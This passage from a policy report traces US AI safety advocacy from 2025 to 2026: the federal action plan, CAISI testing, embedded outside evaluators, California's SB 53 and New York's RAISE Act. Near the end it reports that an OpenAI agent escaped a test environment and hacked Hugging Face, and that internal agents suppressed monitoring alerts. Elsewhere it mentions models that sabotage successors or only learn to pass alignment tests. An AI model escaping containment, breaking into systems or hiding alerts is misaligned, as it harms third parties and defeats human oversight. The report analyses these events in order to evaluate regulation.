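Advocates came closest to getting what they wanted on biosecurity. The White House recommended enforcing the screening requirement, so that institutions could no longer vouch for their own compliance. It also wanted suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, which would make it harder for a buyer turned away by one company to buy from another. The requirement would not apply to buyers without federal research funding. Still, it is one of the few duties the plan would put on anyone outside government. AGORA's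 editors classify the document as applying mainly to the government.

The passage on interpretability is also close to what advocates asked for. The plan says the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", which makes the systems hard to predict and so hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with control of AI systems as one of its subjects. IFP had wanted something on the scale of the Human Genome Project, but the plan doesn't specify the programme's size.

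The White House kept the testing role that CAISI had received in June. Developers could still decline to take part without penalty.

The White House could have changed this through federal contracts, as Americans for Responsible Innovation had suggested. It was willing to use the government's buying power to influence how companies built their models, and recommended a new condition that developers seeking government business keep their models "free from top-down ideological bias". The condition did not include safeguards against weapons of mass destruction.

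IFP's bargain fared similarly. The plan includes faster permits for data centres but doesn't make them conditional on protecting models from theft. Its security conditions for construction are mainly meant to keep foreign technology out of the buildings and the power supply. The plan also recommends technical standards for highly secure data centres for military and intelligence work.

The plan's position on liability was closer to what investors wanted. Carvão and colleagues quote the venture capital firm True Ventures warning against "onerous liability regimes" that would hold developers responsible for what others did with their products. The White House recommended reviewing Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden to make sure they did not advance theories of liability that burdened innovation. It also wanted the commission to try to modify or set aside past orders that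 did so.

The Center for AI Policy wrote plainly of millions of deaths, while the Future of Life Institute wrote about protecting the presidency and consulting the White House Faith Office. Neither got the main thing it asked for. IFP and Americans for Responsible Innovation did better, largely with proposals that gave work to government agencies. This suggests that the burden a proposal placed on AI companies mattered more than its wording, but a handful of submissions is too few to be sure, and whistleblower protection also failed even though it would have placed little burden on companies.

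Businesses welcomed the plan. In statements collected by the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, Box's chief executive, Aaron Levie, called it "quite strong" and praised its mission to win the AI race, and the Business Roundtable, which represents heads of large companies, supported its work on infrastructure, permits and training. Many organisations, including some that broadly shared the administration's aims, had asked for rules on high-risk uses of AI, but IAPP's analysts found only "slight nods" towards such rules in the plan.

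### What the government carried out

The plan's introduction promised "near-term execution", and the White House released three executive orders on the day the plan appeared. Unlike the plan, the orders bind federal agencies. They dealt with ideological bias in the government's own AI, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI. IFP and Americans for Responsible Innovation had both wanted faster permits, but none of the orders covered testing, biosecurity or research on control.

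The White House set no deadlines or budgets for those subjects, so an agency could put off the interpretability programme or the incident response work indefinitely. IAPP also questioned whether the agencies could do everything the plan gave them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI and is involved in much of the plan's safety work, had already lost staff and money. CAISI still continued testing models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

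By late 2026 the government had done more on export controls. The plan recommended closer monitoring of countries where smugglers were likely to divert chips. IFP had explained in March 2025 that the rules at the time let companies in most countries buy up to 1,700 advanced chips without a licence, so a smuggler could collect about 100,000 by setting up 60 shell companies. IFP named Malaysia and Singapore as places to watch, and the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule covers both. The rule also covers rented computing power. The plan did not mention this gap in export controls, but Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked the administration to support a bill that would close it.

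In the plan, the White House only wanted agencies to explore location checks on chips. The idea had since advanced to a bill, the Chip Security Act, which was still before Congress in early December 2026.

IFP also asked for controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip that was slower than the best chips for training a model but 20 per cent faster for running one. The US government banned its sale to China in April 2025 but ended the ban in July, the month the plan was published.

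### Did the comments make a difference?

The comments submitted on the plan were largely about copyright, but IAPP found no mention of the subject in the plan itself. Few organisations had shown much interest in "woke AI", yet it became one of the administration's top priorities. The White House evidently had its own agenda, and a request that matched it may have succeeded for that reason alone.

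Interpretability is the request most likely to have influenced the plan, because the plan matches IFP's argument as well as its request. In March IFP wrote that opaque and unpredictable systems were hard to deploy in the armed forces. In July the White House gave nearly the same reason for its research programme. But IFP's database shows that others had also asked for defence money to make AI more reliable and explainable, and military officials could have reached the same view without reading any of these requests.

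IFP asked the administration to focus the AI Safety Institute on national security, and less than three months later Lutnick announced its successor, CAISI, with much of that focus. Here too, the request may not have caused the change, since Britain had made a similar one in February, before IFP wrote.

Research on public comments gives advocates little reason to claim credit, even when a government document names them. American law generally requires agencies to consider the comments they receive on proposed binding rules, but the White House had no such duty for the action plan because the plan was not a rule. Even where agencies have that duty, about two-thirds of their citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, according to Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026).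 Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to make their decisions easier to defend in court.

Tran and colleagues studied what evidence people send to the government about AI, using 2,664 substantial comments from 40 dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. They found little sign that companies overwhelmed officials with technical material, which they had expected might happen because companies know the most about their own systems. At equal length, comments from civil society organisations contained about 2.3 times as many citations as comments from businesses, and businesses mostly cited websites.

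This is mildly encouraging for groups such as METR, whose main asset is technical knowledge. Tran and colleagues also cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But other work they review finds that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Companies can also make their case through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, where a better-sourced written comment is not much of an advantage.

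## Could safety advance as reliability, through technical standards and audits?

Safety advocates also argued that AI would spread faster if people could trust it. A bank or an army will hesitate to give important work to a system that fails unpredictably, so tests and research that make AI more dependable should help companies sell it. An official could accept this reasoning without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. The Institute for Progress made this argument in March 2025 when it asked for interpretability research, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made trust in American AI a main theme of its advice.

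The White House repeated it in the AI Action Plan, and parts of the software industry agreed. In May 2026 Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI the right home for government testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Avani Desai writes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who assessed the system, which safeguards the assessors examined and what they left out. Her firm, Schellman, sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in executives taking this advice.

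Customers pay mainly for the kinds of safety they notice. If a chatbot promises refunds its owner never authorised, the owner loses money immediately. But a model that could help someone design a pathogen may still do its paid work very well, and customers won't notice if a model misbehaves while its developer is using it internally before release. The reliability argument is therefore a better case for testing in general than for testing for catastrophic risks.

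### How a voluntary test becomes a requirement

A technical standard is a written description of how to make, run or check something. Companies can usually ignore it until somebody they depend on refers to it. A buyer can require it in a contract, and an insurer can charge more or refuse cover to a company that doesn't follow it. A court deciding whether a company was careless can ask whether it followed the standard. Legislators can give a standard legal weight, as the European Union does with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. An advocate who helps to write a standard may influence all of these decisions.

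Business software contracts show how this works. Many companies will not buy software from a supplier without a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's controls over matters such as security and privacy. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, designed these reports, and customers ask for them even where no law requires them. Desai describes a new service that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents from AIUC, a company that also works on insuring them. Testers try out the agent itself and repeat the tests every quarter.

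If a researcher found a reliable way to check whether an agent will obey hostile instructions hidden in an email, AIUC could add the check to its standard. A bank could then require its suppliers to keep their certificates current. A supplier whose agent failed the check would risk losing its certificate and breaking its contract, even if no legislature had discussed the check. An insurer could ask for the same certificate before covering the agent's mistakes.

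A standard can enter the law in a similar way. METR's *Updates* records that in June 2024 METR commented on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) draft guide to the risks of generative AI. NIST published the guide that July, and following it was voluntary. A year later Texas passed an AI law that gives a defence to a company that finds its own violation through internal review and substantially follows the guide or a similar framework. Companies in Texas therefore have a legal reason to follow a guide that a safety group had tried to improve. However, the guide's dozen risks include help with chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control.

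Standards can fail to cover safety in other ways too. A SOC 2 examiner checks whether a company has suitable controls and follows them. A developer might pass the examination by showing that its staff review every safety alert within a day, even if the alerts miss the most dangerous behaviour. Desai warns that an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope can issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system.

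Testing a model alone may also understate what an agent built on it can do. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says that an agent consists of a model and the software around it, and that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testing the complete agent is still expensive.

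### CAISI's tests lose their audience

CAISI could have given tests for catastrophic risk more authority than a private certifier can. It is part of NIST and kept testing frontier models after it was renamed in June 2025. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued after they were revised to fit the Trump administration's directives, according to a Politico report cited by the Miami Herald. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow it to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

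By then the centre was in political trouble. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Chris Fall replaced him. In May the Commerce Department removed the details of the new agreements from its website, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

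The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* points out that the order did not mention CAISI. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency the job of designing a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the Commerce Department has only a consultative role in this, and argues that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead.

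Classifying a test weakens the reliability argument because only people with security clearance can use the test. A bank cannot write it into a contract, and an insurer cannot use it to set a premium. CAISI's unpublished assessments have the same drawback. They may help officials respond to a dangerous model, but customers cannot use them to decide which model to trust.

In 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Progress defended CAISI mainly by showing how it could serve the administration. CAISI survived, but neither the federal government nor the AI companies are legally required to act on its findings. Transformer, whose main funder also supports AI safety work, describes CAISI as "sidelined" but not under threat. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan. Britain's AI Security Institute had almost six times as much money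 and more than three times as many staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI.

Supporters in Congress tried to strengthen CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June, would write CAISI's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more, but a House rule capped the amount. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the bill to let CAISI do "a little bit more" than it already did. The bill would also order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST.

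Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act. It would give CAISI $100 million and require frontier companies to hire auditors licensed by CAISI, though the companies could ignore the auditors' recommendations. The draft lost most of its Democratic support over a section overriding state AI laws, and was left with almost no chance of passing in that Congress. The two representatives have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

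### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Most outside scrutiny of frontier models therefore still depended on private agreements. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents the companies used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning they write before answering.

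That summer, details emerged of how OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face. The incident strengthened the case for giving outside evaluators access earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor while both are still inside the company. Apollo, which evaluates AI systems for deception, wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

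In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged "ongoing, employee-like access" for evaluators such as METR. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord, which includes a commitment to use outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work. Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to the access Anthropic's risk assessors have. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in agreed categories of sensitive material, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

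METR published its first reports under these rules on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

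METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. So Anthropic's right to redact did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome judgement, although it made METR's reasoning harder to check.

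OpenAI named four outside groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms of the others.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Access | Publication |
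|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected unreleased models and training records | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model, with training and monitoring records from that run | Independent, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
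| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Interpretability researchers using Goodfire's own tools | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

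These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's staff cannot have a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list unless OpenAI is involved. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

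OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the assessors would see some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The company also expects to work more closely with the assessors over time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily. He thinks it may satisfy the Accord even though it breaks Altman's pledge.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its agreement lets it publish results only for released models. This is probably the agreement's most important restriction, because Apollo argues that some of the worst loss-of-control risks could arise before release.

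### Who sets the criteria for an audit?

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. In September it had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles included time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is reasonable when a report would help hackers, but it also lets a company announce the fix along with the problem. Anthropic published its own criteria for evaluators, including technical expertise and owning no shares in the company they evaluate.

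Evaluators have also written rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Among other things, it requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they find, and Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is meant to meet this requirement. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. This will help readers compare that work with other evaluations, but the standard cannot force a company to offer better conditions.

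Desai points out that the White House Accord never defines who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. She recommends that assessors disclose their business relationships, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. These rules would suit accredited firms such as hers and might exclude a small research group. Still, Desai concedes that accountants cannot assess every aspect of an AI system, and her questions about conflicts of interest apply to non-profit evaluators too.

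*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) applies an accountant's test to METR and concludes that METR would fail it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should help with staffing. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot ask its government examiner to leave.

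Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report good scores on alignment tests, but training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also finds the companies' safety claims too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could help write standards and judge the quality of the evaluators' work.

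Anthropic's redactions six weeks later showed how hard this will be. Evidence about how AI speeds up research would help outsiders write a standard, but it might also help competitors speed up their own research. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to withhold it, and anyone who wants AI development to slow down has a safety reason to want it withheld. A government evaluator could examine the evidence without publishing it, but the public would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

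## Why did effort move to state legislatures, and what did it win?

CAISI's agreements were voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI had invited the evaluators working inside them, so advocates who wanted legal duties needed a legislature willing to impose them. Congress had not passed a general law on frontier models, but state legislatures could act without Congress or the president. Democrats controlled both chambers in California and New York, and California's legislature had already passed a demanding safety bill in August 2024, before Trump returned to office. States also had attorneys general experienced in suing companies that endangered or misled the public.

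A state law can govern a company nationwide because developers usually sell the same model everywhere. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its final form, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A San Francisco developer could avoid it only by giving up its New York customers. California has even more leverage because many large developers have their headquarters there. Both states mainly require companies to publish information, which people in any state can read online. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's wish to shape AI policies "beyond our borders" while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework.

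### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, California's first attempt. He called it a "commonsense measure" to put into law what large AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. But the bill would also have made companies answer to auditors and courts for how well they kept those promises.

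The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to be able to shut down that model and every copy under its control. The developer also had to write a safety protocol that met a duty of reasonable care, the standard courts apply in negligence cases, so a judge could have asked whether its precautions were good enough and compared them with its competitors'. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Companies that rented out computing power would have had to identify customers who used enough of it to train such a model, and be able to cut them off.

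Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. He also asked a group of researchers to advise the state on what to do instead.

### How the California report shaped SB 53

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), delivered to the state on 17 June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risk and the state gets ways to check what they disclose. It took no position on any particular bill.

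Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. His press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced that he was adding transparency duties for the largest AI companies, based on the report's recommendations. The enacted law also credits the working group in its findings. Few cases of policy influence are so clearly documented, since Wiener changed the bill three weeks after the report and said why. The report also helped politically, because Newsom had convened the researchers himself and would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed their advice.

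Advocates had a formal role in SB 53. A California Legislature analysis lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sources. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The California Governor's Office highlighted the industry in the headline of its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), and promised that the law would build public trust while innovation continued. Advocates had made much the same argument to the Trump administration.

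### What the laws require

The table compares SB 1047 and SB 53 with two versions of New York's RAISE Act. All four use the same size threshold of 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations in training.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with yearly revenue over $500 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | As in SB 53, with an exemption for university research |
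| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Company publishes its own plan and must follow it | Must appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm | Company publishes its own plan "in detail" and must follow it |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No, but the plan must cover the use of outside assessors | No | No, but the plan must cover the use of outside assessors |
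| Ability to shut down | Required | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents | No provision | No provision |
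| Liability and fines | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 still selects models by size, despite Newsom's earlier complaint about that approach. The larger change was in what companies above the threshold must do. Under SB 1047, a court could have judged whether a developer's precautions were adequate, whereas SB 53 leaves that judgement to the developer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that never uses outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so.

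SB 53 also set lower fines than SB 1047 had proposed. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first harmful violation would have been at least $10 million, and far more for an expensive model. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. Developers with less revenue must still report incidents and publish basic information about each model, but GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a copy of the enacted text, shows that only large developers face these fines.

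*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how the whistleblower section shrank late in the process. An engineer who discovered a dangerous flaw might not qualify for the new protection if managing such risks wasn't part of their job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but a danger that broke no law would be harder to report safely.

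SB 53 did add a useful safeguard against loss of control. Large developers must summarize any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and send those summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default.

### How New York came to copy California

New York's bill lost requirements in two stages. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), as introduced in March, required an annual outside audit and protected whistleblowers. It allowed fines of up to 5 per cent of a developer's total spending on computing power for training, and up to 15 per cent for later violations. The version the legislature passed in June dropped the audit and the whistleblower section and capped fines at fixed dollar amounts. It kept the ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical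 harm.

The ban was removed in the second stage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with one modelled on SB 53, copying some of the legislative findings almost word for word. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%. By then, Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, was facing an industry-funded campaign against his run for Congress.

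Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points to a few important differences between New York's law and California's. The most promising for advocates is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office and pay for its work. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York may be able to require more of companies without passing another law. It cannot bring back the release ban, because it can add requirements only on reporting and publication.

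### A first step, or a record of existing practice?

Newsom himself said SB 53 "does a little, not enough". The sharpest criticism is that the law requires safety practices major developers had already adopted. According to its own findings, they had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing safety frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

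Even so, a voluntary promise becomes more useful when breaking it is illegal. Before SB 53, a developer that fell behind a competitor could quietly skip a test it had promised to run. Now it could be fined for skipping the test, and fined again for making a misleading statement about it. A developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law still lets a company openly adopt a weaker plan, so it protects much better against carelessness and broken promises than against a whole industry lowering its standards together.

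*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes the best case for SB 53 as a first step. It argues that legislating too early may lock in the wrong rules, while legislating too late may fail to prevent serious harm. Disclosure gives the state evidence for writing better rules. Ziosi and colleagues want California to build more capacity to evaluate models, ensure that serious incidents are reported to it, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several of them worked on the 2025 California report, so they are defending an approach they helped design, though they also say that SB 53 should not be the final step.

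Other supporters like the law because it requires so little. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises it for relying on disclosure rather than technical requirements or approval before release, which leaves companies room to experiment. Broad support probably helped SB 53 pass, but it will make the law harder to strengthen, because a legislator who proposed adding audits would keep only the first group of supporters.

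### The fight over preemption

Congress can override state laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of this moratorium said that companies could not cope with fifty sets of rules. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to pressure the states. SB 53 was still before the California legislature at the time, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while the Senate was considering the moratorium.

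Safety advocates opposed the moratorium, but they could not have defeated it alone in a Republican Congress. Child-safety groups feared that it would block laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Republican governors and attorneys general did not want the federal government to take away their states' powers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She briefly agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, then backed out and proposed removing the moratorium from the bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

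The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once he had clearly lost, and many of his colleagues had been willing to accept it earlier. The coalition defended the states' right to pass laws of any kind, and few of its members were thinking about catastrophic risk. That defense was enough to save SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but the same allies might not support stricter rules for frontier models. A future preemption bill that spared child-safety laws could split the coalition.

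The administration kept trying to preempt state AI laws. An attempt to do so through the annual defence bill failed in late 2025, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order against those laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the order's two main tools as lawsuits by the Justice Department and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with a federal statute. Congress had not passed a frontier AI statute that could create such a conflict.

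Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and it remained binding after her amendments the following March. Illinois then passed a frontier law. By October 2026 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* counted three states with such laws, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The order therefore failed to confine frontier regulation to California. It may have discouraged other states that needed the broadband money, but this would be hard to detect because there is no record of bills that were never introduced. Hochul said she weakened the RAISE Act because it lacked specificity, and the version she agreed to closely followed a law that the order also threatened.

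Advocates also had to worry that Congress would make SB 53 a national standard and bar states from going further, turning a law meant as a first step into the limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote its November 2025 critique of SB 53 to argue against this outcome, and preemption came up again in the Senate's 2026 talks on AI legislation.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before the RAISE Act, so most of the early experience comes from California. The public can read the companies' safety frameworks and their reports on new models, but not much else. CalMatters (2025) explained that nobody can obtain incident reports through a public records request, though officials may share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymous summary until 2027, so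 at the end of 2026 the public had no official count of reported incidents. New York's first summary is due in 2028.

The published documents did give outsiders something to check. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. A year earlier, the group could have accused OpenAI only of bad faith, whereas under SB 53 its complaint could lead to a fine, but only if the attorney general agrees and sues.

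A harder test came in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the attack and that Wiener considers this gap a mistake. The law's definitions show how this could happen. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a cyberattack counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without causing any injury, but only if its behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

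SB 1047 would have set a lower threshold for reporting. It required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested, or if technical controls failed critically, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act had similar wording when it passed in June 2025. New York then adopted California's definitions along with the rest of SB 53, so its law will probably have the same gap when it takes effect.

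The attack led OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, to ask California to make the law tougher (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company asked that the law "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Advocates had spent two years trying to get companies to accept stronger duties, and this one accident accomplished more than most of their arguments had. But such a request is easy to make during a scandal, and its value will depend on which amendments OpenAI supports once a bill exists.

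California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August without waiting for amendments, and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes claims that OpenAI had created a public nuisance and made deceptive promises about safety. Both claims rest on legal ideas much older than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, which could cost the company far more than a $1 million fine. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

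In the first serious case, then, California's general laws have been more useful to the attorney general than the law written for frontier AI. Disclosure may still be helping him. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's account of internal agents that suppressed monitoring alerts, and a research report in which the company found more capable models harder to supervise. Whether or not SB 53 prompted those publications, they show that a company's disclosures can be used as evidence against it, which may lead companies to disclose as little as the law allows.

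California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. Its review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which would take another bill to change.

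## What did advocates gain by turning to voters, the public and the courts?

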